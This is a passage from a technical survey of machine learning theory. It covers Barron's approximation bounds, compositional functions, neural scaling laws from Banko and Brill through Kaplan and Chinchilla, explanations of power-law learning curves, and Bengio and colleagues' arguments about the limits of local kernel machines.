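The exponent also depends on p, and p = 2 is a weak assumption. If a function of 100 inputs has smoothness p = 50, its minimax rate for squared error is n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves the error. The curse disappears if smoothness increases in proportion to the number of inputs.

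In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993), Barron found a condition of this kind that suits neural networks. It depends on a number C, calculated by writing the function as a sum of waves, multiplying the size of each wave by its frequency, and adding up the results. If C is finite, a network with one hidden layer of k units can approximate the function with a squared error of at most (2RC)²/k on inputs within a distance R of zero. The exponent of k does not depend on the number of inputs, so doubling the number of units halves the bound however many inputs the function has.

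The proof treats the function as an average over infinitely many possible hidden units. Drawing k of them at random from the right distribution gives an estimate of that average, with a squared error that shrinks as 1/k, as in an opinion poll.

Barron proved that if a method combines k functions chosen before the target is known, its squared error cannot shrink faster than about k^(−2/d) for some target functions in the same class. With d = 100 inputs, halving that error takes about 10¹⁵ times as many fixed functions. There are exponentially many waves of the same frequency, and a fixed list has to include nearly all of them, while a network can adjust its units to the waves present in the target.

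A kernel machine with a fixed kernel is subject to this limit because its choice of templates does not depend on the function to be learned. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat knew of no reason why hidden units should do much better than Gaussian kernels, but a reason emerged a year later that applied even to networks with a single hidden layer.

Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* also bounded the error in terms of the number of examples, n. With a suitable number of units, the error is at most a constant times C√((d/n) log n), so halving the bound takes a little more than four times as many examples, whatever the dimension d.

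However, C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d, and then the network needs exponentially many units. Barron gives many examples in which C grows only in proportion to d or its square root, and suggests that functions in science and engineering may often be of this kind. This doesn't establish that C is moderate for the function that maps photographs to the names of objects. He also knew of no fast algorithm that provably finds the right units.

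### Functions built from small parts

A function may depend on thousands of inputs while each step in computing it involves only a few. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, use this example with eight inputs:

f = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

Four functions each combine a pair of inputs, two more combine those results, and a seventh produces the output. Each of the seven functions has only two inputs. Vision might work like this if nearby pixels form edges, edges form strokes, and strokes form letters.

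Poggio and colleagues compare how many units two kinds of network need to approximate a function to within ε everywhere. For smoothness 2 and d inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) units to cover all smooth functions. If the target function has a tree structure, a deep network with the same structure needs on the order of (d − 1)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the network with one hidden layer needs 10,000 units for eight inputs, while the deep network needs 70. For 1,024 inputs, the figures are 10⁵¹² and about 10,000.

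The figure for one hidden layer is for the hardest smooth function, which may not have a tree structure, so it does not by itself prove that shallow networks fail on trees. The deep network's connections must include those of the target but need not match them exactly. According to Poggio and colleagues, the main advantage of convolutional networks comes from the small number of inputs at each step, not from using the same weights at every position in the image.

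This result answered a question that Poggio and Smale had raised in 2003. They had found no general argument in learning theory for machines with many layers, and called this "somewhat of a puzzle", given how hierarchical the visual cortex is.

A compact network does not automatically learn from few examples. In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) proved that deep networks with few connections and a suitable architecture achieve the minimax rate for composed functions, apart from logarithmic factors. The potential gain is large, since at the minimax rate for p = 2, halving the error takes 8 times the data for an unrestricted function of eight inputs but 2.8 times for a function of two.

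### Locality and composition in recent theory

The theorems on composed functions assume a well-chosen network, and recent work examines how networks learn such structure from data. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studied convolutional networks of infinite width, whose training is simple enough to analyse mathematically. These networks avoid the curse if the target is local, meaning that it depends on small neighbourhoods of pixels, and they adapt to the size of those neighbourhoods. (The word "local" has a different meaning for a local *kernel*, where it concerns the distance between whole images.) Because these networks behave like kernel machines, a kernel with the right structure can avoid the curse too.

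Favero also studied artificial data from simple grammars, in which random rules build large features out of smaller ones, as phrases combine into sentences. The number of examples that a diffusion model (a generator that learns to remove noise) needs to learn such a grammar grows only polynomially with the size of each example. If it grew as the square, doubling that size would require four times as many examples. The theory also predicts an abrupt change at a certain stage of the generating process, and experiments on images and text confirmed it. This is evidence that natural data have some hierarchical structure, but not that they follow grammars this simple.

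There is also a general reason to expect composition, since a computer runs any program as a sequence of operations on a few bits each. Every function that a program can compute quickly is therefore a composition of a manageable number of small parts. Poggio made this point in the subtitle of a 2023 paper, "Efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse". If people recognize objects by some feasible computation, object recognition is also such a composition.

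But the property is too common to guarantee successful learning. Encryption functions have it too, and by Valiant's argument no feasible algorithm can learn them from examples if the cipher is strong. A function with few parts needs only a small network and training set, but the learner still has to discover the parts. Maleki and colleagues describe many statistical problems with this kind of gap, where the data contain enough information to reveal a hidden structure but no known fast algorithm can find it.

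## Measured scaling laws against the predicted rates

In theory, more photographs or text could improve a learner rapidly or almost not at all, depending on how much of the data's structure it exploits. To measure the actual rate, researchers have to train the same method on more and more data and record the error. They began doing this on a large scale in the 2000s with text, the first kind of data they could collect by the billion.

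### Simple methods and a lot of text

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied a grammar-checking task: choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". A program receives a sentence with the word removed and must fill the gap. Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so Banko and Brill could assemble a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained four simple learners on increasingly large portions of it and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which was not a source of the training text.

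Average accuracy on ten sets of confusable words rose by a roughly constant amount each time the training text grew tenfold, up to a billion words. Between a million words and a billion, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 98.8%, and on "among" and "between" from 81.8% to 90.2%. If the error falls as a power law, n^(−a), where n is the number of words, these figures give exponents a of about 0.16 and 0.09. At the second rate, halving the remaining errors on "among" and "between" would take about 2.3 trillion words.

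The improvement depended on correct labels. Banko and Brill also started with a million correctly labelled words and used ten versions of the classifier to label more text, keeping only the cases that all ten gave the same label. Accuracy on "then" and "than" peaked at 97.2% with 100 million additional words and fell to 95.9% with 500 million.

They concluded that the field should put more effort into larger training collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. A follow-up, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), tested the claim on an even simpler task, estimating how often each word occurs. Most estimates settled within a billion words, but some did not.

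Machine translation researchers took the approach much further. Their programs used *n-gram* models, which estimate a word's probability from how often it has followed the few words before it. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained such models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and stored up to 300 billion sequences. Most possible sequences never occur even in that much text, so a model needs a *smoothing* rule for the missing ones. Their rule, which they named Stupid Backoff, needed little computation and approached the quality of the best established method as the training text grew.

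Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, drew general advice from such results. In speech recognition and translation, they wrote, simple models with a lot of data always beat elaborate models with less, and memorizing specific phrases was a good policy. They answered worries about the curse of dimensionality by arguing that much web data consists of events that are individually rare but collectively frequent, so a model that discards rare events to stay small loses more than it gains. They also suspected that many tasks have a threshold of sufficient data, citing a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs and worked poorly with thousands of photographs but quite well with millions. They thought that a billion or so examples often give "essentially" a closed set of everything that matters.

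*Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (KDnuggets, 2015) points out that the "simple" models Halevy and colleagues contrasted with elaborate ones could have millions of adjustable parameters. Their advice therefore also went against the old rule about weights and examples.

### Hestness and the first curves for deep networks

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the first broad measurements for deep networks. At the Chinese company Baidu, they trained networks for translation, word prediction, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of increasing size, and chose a suitable model size for each subset. They described the error on new cases as

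error = a·n^(−b) + c,

where n is the number of training examples and c is the error that no amount of data removes. On small training sets the networks did little better than guessing. Then came a long stretch where the error followed a power law, with exponents b from about 0.07 for word prediction to about 0.3 for speech and images.

Better architectures usually lowered the whole error curve without changing its slope, so a better design had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, however much data there was. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular networks, however, building in more symmetry made the error fall faster. Hestness and colleagues compared designs already known to work for each task, so their result does not rule out a design with a better exponent.

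### Kaplan's laws for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict the next token of web text, separately varying the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computing. The networks had between 768 weights and 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and positions, and the training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens.

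They measured the *loss*, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. When neither of the other two quantities held the model back, the loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 for N weights, and

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 for D tokens.

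The second formula gives a loss of 4.05 for 22 million tokens and 2.09 for 23 billion. Ten times as much text lowers the loss by 20%, and ten times as many weights lowers it by 16%. Ten times as much computation, divided as well as possible between weights and training, lowers it by 11%, an exponent of 0.05. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little within a wide range.

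Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computing power should be used to train a larger model. With 100 times as much computing power, the model should be about 29 times as large, and the training text only 3.5 times as large.

### Hoffmann's fit and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula with a separate term for each shortage:

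L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. No method can remove all of this loss, because people can continue the same sentence in several ways.

According to the formula, DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had too many weights for the amount of text it was trained on. It had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The limited number of weights added about 0.05 to its loss and the limited text added 0.25, bringing the predicted loss to 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 0.08 for the limited weights and 0.16 for the limited text, bringing the predicted loss to 1.94. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly all the tests, and scored 67.5% to Gopher's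 60% on a large collection of exam questions. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing weights and text at the same rate, which became the usual starting point for planning a training run.

The published formula was slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a graph in the 2022 paper and fitted them again. They obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37.

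They had become suspicious because error margins as narrow as the original ones would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The Chinchilla team later traced the problem to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The corrected formula supports the team's advice to increase weights and text about equally better than the original did. With 100 times the computation, the original formula implies 8 times the weights and 12.5 times the text, while the corrected one implies 10.6 and 9.4 times.

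Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan to how the earlier team had lowered the learning rate during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and found other causes, including how his team had counted the last layer's computation and the settings it had used for small models. Scaling laws are therefore less like laws of physics than the name suggests, because two careful teams can measure the same kind of network and give different advice due to details neither thought important.

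### The dimension that each exponent implies

For a learner that assumes only smoothness, squared error is predicted to shrink as n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions. If the measured error shrinks as n^(−a), the corresponding number of dimensions is d = 4/a − 4.

| Measurement | Exponent for data | d that would give it | Data needed to halve the quantity |
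|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill, "then" or "than" | 0.16 | 21 | 70 times |
| Banko and Brill, "among" or "between" | 0.09 | 41 | 2,300 times |
| Hestness, word prediction | 0.07 | 53 | 20,000 times |
| Hestness, ImageNet | 0.31 | 9 | 9 times |
| Kaplan, web text | 0.095 | 38 | 1,500 times |
| Hoffmann, original fit | 0.28 | 10 | 12 times |
| Hoffmann, corrected fit | 0.37 | 7 | 7 times |

All of these values of d are far smaller than the number of raw inputs. With 150,528 inputs, the exponent for ImageNet photographs should have been about 0.00003, less than a ten-thousandth of what Hestness and colleagues measured. Kaplan's networks read up to 1,024 tokens at a time. If each token counts as one dimension, training on ten times as much text should have lowered the loss by about 0.9%, but it lowered the loss by 20%.

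The ImageNet figure is also better than intrinsic dimension alone would suggest. The 26 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated would give exponents between 0.13 and 0.09. The networks seem to have used structure beyond smoothness on a low-dimensional surface, some of it built into their convolutional design.

The values of d are only illustrations. The formula is for worst-case squared error, while the ImageNet row gives the share of wrong answers and the language rows give the loss defined above. It is also unclear what it would mean for a function of tokens to be smooth, since each token is a choice from a list.

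The constant term makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the loss of a very large model is exactly 1.69 + 410.7/D^0.28. The loss is then 2.93 with a billion tokens and 2.03 with 100 billion. A power law with no constant, fitted to these two points, has an exponent of 0.08, which gives d = 46 instead of 10. Much of the apparent gap between Kaplan's exponent and Hoffmann's may come from whether the fit includes a constant. The constant also means that the 1,500 in Kaplan's row is not a real forecast, because a loss of 2 cannot halve if 1.7 of it cannot be removed.

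The measured rates are slow by the standards of classical statistics. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that when a model has a fixed number of parameters and more examples (n) than parameters, its error normally shrinks as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1). The exponents for neural networks are smaller in magnitude, so their error falls much more slowly than classical statistics predicts for a simple model of the right form, though still much faster than the crude argument from dimensions implies.

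The laws are predictable enough to plan with, but an exponent below 0.1 also means that loss falls very slowly as the amount of text grows. With an exponent of 0.095, each further 20% reduction in loss takes ten times as much text as the one before. Five such reductions would bring the loss to a third of its starting value and take 100,000 times the text.

### Three explanations of the power laws

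Nobody has established why the error follows a power law over such long ranges. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose one geometric explanation in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They assume the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, which a network with N weights can divide into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network fits a flat piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width, because the flat piece misses only the curvature. The loss is the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for weights would then imply a d of about 53.

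The same reasoning for examples without noise gives n^(−4/d), which differs little from the statistical rate when d is large. Sharma and Kaplan measured d as the dimension of the data as represented near the output of a trained network, rather than using the number of raw inputs. This makes the theory more realistic but less useful for prediction, because one must train a network before knowing the dimension that is supposed to determine how well it learns.

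Hutter's explanation needs no geometry at all. His learner is a lookup table. It stores every item it has met together with the item's label, and it fails on any item it has not met before. Its error after n examples is therefore the probability that the next item is new:

error = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ,

where θᵢ is the probability of item i. If there are 1,000 equally likely items, the error is down to about 0.005% after 10,000 examples. But real data often have a long tail of rare items. Word frequencies roughly follow *Zipf's law*, by which the probability of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some small α.

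The power law follows in three steps:

1. After n examples, the learner has met most items with a probability above 1/n and few of the others.
2. The probability i^(−(1+α)) falls below 1/n at about i = n^(1/(1+α)), so the items beyond that point are mostly still unknown.
3. The total probability of all items beyond position i is proportional to i^(−α). Putting in the value of i from step 2 gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)).

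For α = 0.1 the exponent is 0.09, close to Kaplan's figure for text. A learner with this exponent still fails on about 34% of items after a million examples and 18% after a billion. These failure rates undercut Halevy and colleagues' hope for a closed set. If the tail is long enough, a billion examples fall far short of covering what matters, and rare items keep turning up at a slowly falling rate.

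Hutter's table also has an infinite VC dimension, yet it learns steadily from every distribution. He calls it a toy model, and its main defect is that it never generalizes from one item to another. It shows that a small exponent can come from the data alone, even when the learner makes no mistakes on items it has already seen.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive both explanations from one model. A language model may have to write a sonnet, a Python program or a chess move, and these call for different rules. Brill imagines all possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighbouring points if the same rule works for both. He assigns these links at random, reasoning that a general-purpose learner's input format has nothing to do with the structure of any particular task. Physicists call this kind of model *percolation* and have long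 studied it.

If links are sparse, the points form many separate clusters. Near a critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law, so there are a few big subtasks and many small ones. This is a version of the rare-pattern explanation, and it matches a proposal by Michaud and colleagues that networks acquire separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and the problem becomes the geometric one of fitting a single function on a surface.

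The model fits the known data less well in its details. At the critical density, with six or more dimensions and a network of the usual kind, it predicts an exponent of 1/2 for data, while Brill gives about 0.1 as typical of real networks. A giant cluster with around 40 dimensions would give 0.1, but the dimension would then have to be supplied from outside the theory, as it is in Sharma and Kaplan's. Brill tested his formulas only on artificial data generated from the model.

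Some separate evidence supports the idea of distinct skills. Favero found that in large trained networks, particular directions of change in the weights affect particular tasks, so people can combine or remove abilities by adding and subtracting sets of weights. This is consistent with the idea that networks learn many separable subtasks during training, but it does not show that the frequencies of those subtasks produce the scaling laws.

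In all three explanations, the data is the main cause. If that is right, the exponents measured on web text may not apply to other kinds of training data, such as mathematical problems with checked solutions.

### Why a good rate is not enough

A learner's exponent describes its behaviour as the data increase, and may be irrelevant at the amounts of data people have. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, gives an extreme example. His algorithm lists computer programs in a fixed order and treats each as a learning method. Given n examples, it trains the first log n programs on 99% of the examples, tests them on the remaining 1% and returns the best result.

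With enough examples, the list will include any given learning program, even one not yet invented. If the best program that runs within a chosen time limit has an exponent below 1/2, Nakkiran's algorithm matches it on every data source. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because they fix the number of examples before choosing a data source on which the learner fails, while Nakkiran's result fixes the data source and lets the number of examples grow as large as necessary.

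With a billion examples, Nakkiran's algorithm gets only as far as programs about five bits long, which cannot do anything useful. Nakkiran presents it as a warning against judging learners by their rates alone. The warning applies to pessimistic arguments as well as optimistic ones, because neither a theorem about the limit nor a good exponent shows how well a method works at realistic sizes. The measured scaling laws are more informative because they cover sizes that people have used.

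### From loss to abilities

The loss, which is the average of −ln p, has turned out to be easy to predict. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The early arguments were about abilities (recognizing objects, understanding language and reasoning) rather than the loss, and abilities are harder to forecast.

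A slow decline in a system's error rate can rapidly increase what the system can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. With a 5% chance of error at each step, the system succeeds 0.6% of the time. With a 1% chance it succeeds 37% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance it succeeds 90% of the time. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that the system completes half the time. Real mistakes are not independent, and a system that notices and repairs its errors does better. The example only shows why a loss curve does not directly give the success rate on long tasks.

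Conversely, a model may improve at predicting text in ways that do not help with a particular task. The loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a mathematical proof are ordinary words that a weak model also predicts well.

By 2026 the abilities of large models had advanced a long way. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, writes that they can produce substantial programs, reorganize existing ones and solve algorithmic problems that were previously out of reach. He also credits recent *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, with impressive results in mathematics. His assessment carries more weight because he is sceptical of scaling in general.

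Only part of this progress came from moving along the curves that Kaplan and Hoffmann had measured. Reasoning models start as ordinary language models trained to predict text, then go through *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) gives some idea of the size of the effect. On that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while the reasoning model o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

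The step from 12% to 74% combines a new training method with longer work on each problem, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two. The steps from 74% to 93% came entirely from *inference compute*, the computing used to answer questions after training. Tools also raised scores. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its small reasoning model o4-mini solved 92.7% of that year's AIME problems unaided and 99.5% when it could run Python programs. OpenAI was reporting on its own products, but anyone can check the answers to the tests.

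Results on novel puzzles show the same influence. ARC-AGI is a set of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, which its designers meant to be hard to solve from memory. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3, trained on some of the public puzzles, solved 76% of a hidden set within the cost limit and 88% with about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The extra computing raised o3's score by 12 points, and a much larger gain came with the change from GPT-4o to o3, a different kind of model.

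A new flagship model did not necessarily need more training compute than the last. *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5*, a September 2025 article by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less than its predecessor. According to Epoch, OpenAI gained more from additional training of a smaller model than it would have from another very large initial training run. OpenAI has not published the numbers, and Epoch expected later models to use more compute again.

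Current systems refute the old claim that such abilities were out of reach for machine learning. They do not show that more text and more weights alone would have been enough, because people also changed the training task, the way the model answers and the tools it can use. The new methods do not explain all of the progress either. Zhao notes that the successful reasoning models all build on a model first trained on large amounts of text, and that reinforcement learning without that start has had trouble producing skills that carry over from one task to another.

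### Limited text and shrinking returns

The supply of text is a more practical worry than any theorem. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would run out between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Geman and colleagues had doubted that anyone could collect enough examples for perception. The similar worry today is that there may not be enough data for further progress.

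Hoffmann's formula suggests that this limit is less severe than it sounds, at least for the loss. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the shortage of text adds 0.16 to the loss by the original fit and 0.08 by the corrected one. With 300 trillion tokens, it would add 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. Most of the possible improvement from more text of this kind would therefore come before the text ran out. However, this extrapolates to 600 times the largest training set in the study. The result can also support the pessimists, because if so little loss remains to be removed, more web text may bring few new abilities.

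Developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, and that the benefit of further repetition faded. In reinforcement learning, the program generates much of its own training material by attempting problems, so the supply depends much more on how many problems people can pose and check than on how much prose they have written.

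Coveney and Succi (2025) use the exponents themselves as an argument in *The Wall Confronting Large Language Models*. Both work on the simulation of physical systems, where it is normal to ask how much computing a given accuracy costs. Their main argument is simple:

1. The error of large language models falls with an exponent of around 0.1 or less.
2. Scientific work needs errors far smaller than these models make.
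3. With an exponent of 0.1, an error ten times smaller takes ten billion times the resources.
4. So scaling cannot make the models reliable enough for science.

By comparison, the error in a simulation that averages random samples usually has an exponent of 1/2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the work, and people already consider that slow. Coveney and Succi suggest that the scaling laws have low exponents because a network's nonlinear layers turn well-behaved bell-curve inputs into outputs with much heavier tails. This lets the network represent complicated patterns but also makes large errors more common. They also cite Calude and Longo's observation that larger data sets contain more accidental correlations, whatever their subject. Coveney and Succi recommend gaining more insight into the structure of each problem, which is similar to what Geman and colleagues recommended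 in 1992.

The arithmetic in the third step is correct, but the exponent in the first step depends on what counts as error. The low figures for language come mainly from fits to the whole loss, including the part that reflects real variety in how people write. A model is not making a mistake when it gives several good continuations a fair share of the probability. If that part is removed using the corrected Hoffmann fit, reducing the rest tenfold takes about 540 times the text and 750 times the weights. Computing grows with the product of the two, so it would have to increase about 400,000-fold. That is still an enormous increase, but it is 25,000 times smaller than a factor of ten billion.

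The loss also does not measure how often a model answers scientific questions incorrectly. When answers can be checked reliably, errors can fall far faster than any power law as the model makes more attempts. If each attempt at a proof has an independent one-in-ten chance of being correct, at least one of 50 attempts will be correct 99.5% of the time, and a proof checker can identify it. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes. A model that relied on accidental correlations would do badly on text it had not trained on, and the scaling laws measure loss on such text.

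The argument still largely holds where nothing can check the answers. Zhao sorts tasks into five levels by the quality of their feedback, and his main claim is that a task's level predicts the effect of scaling better than any property of the model. Tasks like formal proofs are at the top, because a program can verify every output immediately. Tasks like image classification are in the middle, because each example is informative but noisy. The lower levels include tasks where the target shifts in response to the learner, as when websites adapt to a search engine's ranking, and tasks where no observation could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

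This is a better explanation than the exponents for why programming and mathematics advanced so quickly. But Zhao allows that small changes to a task can move it from one level to another. A vague request for a working program, for example, becomes checkable when someone writes tests for it. For many scientific questions, the only test is an experiment that takes months, which makes the slow rates that worry Coveney and Succi harder to avoid.

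## Why kernel machines were said not to scale

Most of the scaling laws measured since 2017 describe neural networks. Ten years earlier many researchers preferred kernel machines, and a group in Montreal argued that the usual kind would need an impossible number of examples for the tasks of AI. The theorems appeared in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) and, in a shorter form, in the same researchers' *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. Bengio and LeCun added experiments in 2007. The argument has four steps:

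1. A machine with a local kernel builds its answer at each point mainly from the stored examples nearby.
2. So each separate rise or fall of the function it has to learn needs examples of its own.
3. The functions behind vision, language and reasoning rise and fall a great many times, and the number may grow exponentially with the number of ways in which the data vary.
4. So nobody could collect enough examples for such a machine to learn them.

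### Matching templates

A kernel machine computes

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x is the new input, x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, and K is the kernel. Training chooses the weights α and the constant b. If there are two classes, the sign of f(x) decides between them. The Gaussian kernel is

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²),

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two inputs and σ is the width of the kernel. Two identical images score 1. At a distance of one width the score is 0.37, at two widths 0.02, and at three widths 0.0001.

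Bengio and LeCun called kernel machines "little more than souped-up template matchers". Each stored example acts as a template, which contributes to the answer only when the new input closely resembles it. Training can change how much each template counts but not the template itself.

They illustrated how much computation this takes with an imaginary task, finding a pattern of 5 by 5 pixels somewhere in a white image of a million pixels. A template covers the whole image, so the machine needs a separate one for every position of the pattern. With 1,000 possible positions, comparing all the templates with a new image takes a billion operations. A small detector that looks at only 25 pixels and moves from position to position needs 25,000. If the image contains two patterns that move independently, the machine needs a million templates and a trillion operations, while two small detectors need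 50,000 operations. A cluttered background requires even more templates, because they have to cover the possible backgrounds too.

A network with a single layer of small detectors already avoids this problem, so a lack of layers is not the only cause. Bengio and LeCun accepted that a kernel could avoid it too, if it gave high scores to any two images of the same thing. But they pointed out that nearly 50 years of research had not produced a fully satisfactory kernel like this, even for digits, and that one designed for digits might be useless for anything else.

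### Counting Gaussians

The first theorem comes from a 2002 paper by Michael Schmitt. With a single input, a sum of k Gaussians of equal width plus a constant can equal zero at no more than 2k points. For example, one Gaussian is a single bump, so it can cross a level at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down.

Bengio and colleagues extended this to any number of inputs by following the function along a straight line. Along the line, every Gaussian is a one-dimensional Gaussian of the same width, but lower the farther its centre is from the line. A boundary that crosses some line m times therefore needs at least m/2 Gaussians, and at least as many training examples, since each Gaussian is centred on one. In their example, a wavy boundary between two classes crosses a line 19 times, so the machine needs at least 10 Gaussians. A learner designed to fit regular waves could describe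 the same boundary with a few numbers, such as the height and length of a wave.

They also pointed out a gap in this reasoning, which is that the machine doesn't need to reproduce the exact boundary. If most of the data lie far from the waves, a straight boundary through the middle may be good enough, and two Gaussians can produce it. The later paper therefore states only that if a certain accuracy requires 2k crossings along some line, the machine needs at least k Gaussians.

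This theorem alone is not much of an obstacle. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it allows up to 120,000 crossings along one line. The number of examples needed becomes impossibly large only if the function varies along many directions at once, so that the variations multiply.

### Parity

Changing any single bit of a string changes its parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). Bengio and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with Gaussians of equal width centred on strings of d bits needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to get the parity of every such string right. For 20 bits that is 524,288 Gaussians, half the number of possible strings.

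With two bits, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 are the corners of a square. A kernel machine can place a Gaussian of weight 1 on 00 and another on 11, with a width that makes each Gaussian equal 0.5 at neighbouring corners, and set b to −1.1. Then f is 1 + 0.25 − 1.1 = 0.15 at the two even corners and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.1 at the two odd ones. The machine classifies all four strings correctly with two Gaussians, the minimum that the theorem allows.

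The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose first that b is zero. By induction on the number of bits, every string then needs its own Gaussian, with a positive weight if the string is even and a negative weight if it is odd.
2. Now allow a constant b. Every string has the same number of other strings at each distance, so on these points the constant has the same effect as adding one fixed amount to all the weights. That amount can supply the right sign for the even strings or for the odd ones, but not for both. The other half still need Gaussians of their own.

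The result depends on restricting the centres to data points. If the centres can be anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians are enough to compute the parity of d bits, or 21 for 20 bits. Bengio and colleagues placed them at equal distances along the diagonal from 00…0 to 11…1, with weights alternating between 1 and −1. The point on the diagonal closest to a string depends only on how many 1s the string contains, so if the Gaussians are narrow enough, the one centred at that point gives the sum the right sign. The outputs are extremely small for strings far from the diagonal, but only their signs matter. This construction proves that a compact solution exists, but it doesn't show that a learner with movable centres would find it.

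Bengio and colleagues trained an SVM to compute the parity of 15-bit strings, using 4,000 of the 32,768 possible strings. It was wrong on 90% of new strings, much worse than guessing. Nearly 90% of the new strings differed by a single bit from some training string. The kernel was so narrow that the SVM gave these strings their neighbour's label, which was always wrong because changing one bit changes the parity. Reversing all the SVM's answers would have made most of them right, but only because the training strings were so densely packed. In all their parity experiments, SVMs were wrong on at least half of the new strings.

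The researchers who used parity to argue against kernel machines conceded that it is an artificial problem, and no one has shown that recognizing a face resembles it. They replied that the difficulty is not limited to strings of bits, because parity can be turned into a smooth function of continuous inputs that still rises and falls many times.

### Smoothness against locality

The designer of a Gaussian kernel machine can adjust the width σ. A wide kernel uses evidence from far away, which seems to avoid the problem of locality, but the machine can no longer follow a complicated boundary. If the width is four times the diameter of the data, all pairs of examples have nearly the same similarity score. Bengio and colleagues proved that as the width grows, the boundary of an SVM approaches a flat one, like that of a weighted sum of pixels.

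With a narrow kernel, the boundary can bend, but its direction at each point depends almost entirely on the examples within about two widths. That direction is a weighted sum of the differences between the point and its neighbours. Suppose the data vary in 100 independent ways and only five examples are close enough to matter. The boundary can then respond to only five directions of change out of 100, those in which the five examples happened to fall.

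Including more neighbours does not help much in high dimensions, because they are far away. If data are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube containing 1% of them has sides 1% as long with one input, 63% as long with ten inputs, and 95% as long with a hundred. A neighbourhood with sides that long covers nearly the full range of every input, so averaging over it removes most of the detail.

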